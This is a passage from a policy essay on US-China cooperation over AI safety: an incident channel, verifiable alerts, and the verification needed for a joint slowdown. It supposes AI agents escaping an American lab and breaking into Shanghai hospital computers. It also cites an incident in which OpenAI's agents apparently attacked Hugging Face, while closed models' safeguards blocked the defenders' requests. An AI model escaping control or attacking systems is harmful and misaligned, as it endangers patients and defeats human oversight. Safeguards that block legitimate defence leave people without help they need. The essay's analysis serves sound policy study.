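The rivalry continued during the talks. America tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the Shenzhen summit. That same week it joined eight partners in an effort to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China (EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026)). Still, leaders who believed that nothing could interrupt the race would have had little reason to set up a channel. Bessent, who says that losing AI to China would be the end, proposed the channel. The topics he announced for the talks bear directly on loss of control. In a speech on 10 November, he said that they would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

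### Why safety cooperation may not need trust

Some kinds of cooperation help both countries even if each thinks the worst of the other. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that both have a selfish interest in containing AI-driven cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and third countries. Neither would have to share its best models or slow down. Experts interviewed in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) also thought the two countries could work together on cybersecurity and crisis management.

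Suppose that AI agents escape from an American laboratory and break into hospital computers in Shanghai. Chinese officials see an attack from American addresses and have to decide whether Washington ordered it. If the Americans say only that it was an accident, their message would be worth little, because it might be a lie. But if they also list the addresses being used and explain how to shut the agents out, Chinese engineers can test that information within minutes and use it without having to believe the Americans.

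Reporting embarrasses the company involved and might show attackers where to look. Zhang and Du compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, since everyone gains from other people's reports but would rather not publish their own. A channel between governments reduces both problems by keeping the first warning private, though somebody still has to make companies tell their own government.

The incident at Hugging Face shows that help can come from a rival country without a treaty. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, told the Security Council that his team had tried to defend itself against OpenAI's agents with closed American models, but the models' safeguards had blocked its requests. The team used an open Chinese model instead.

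An agreement to slow down would be harder than any of this. Amodei suggested to the Security Council that countries begin with agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then set up a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have begun with the alerts, where a country would gain little from falsely reporting an accident. During a joint slowdown, a country that secretly kept training could gain months on its rival, so an agreement on speed would need inspectors or another way to check compliance.
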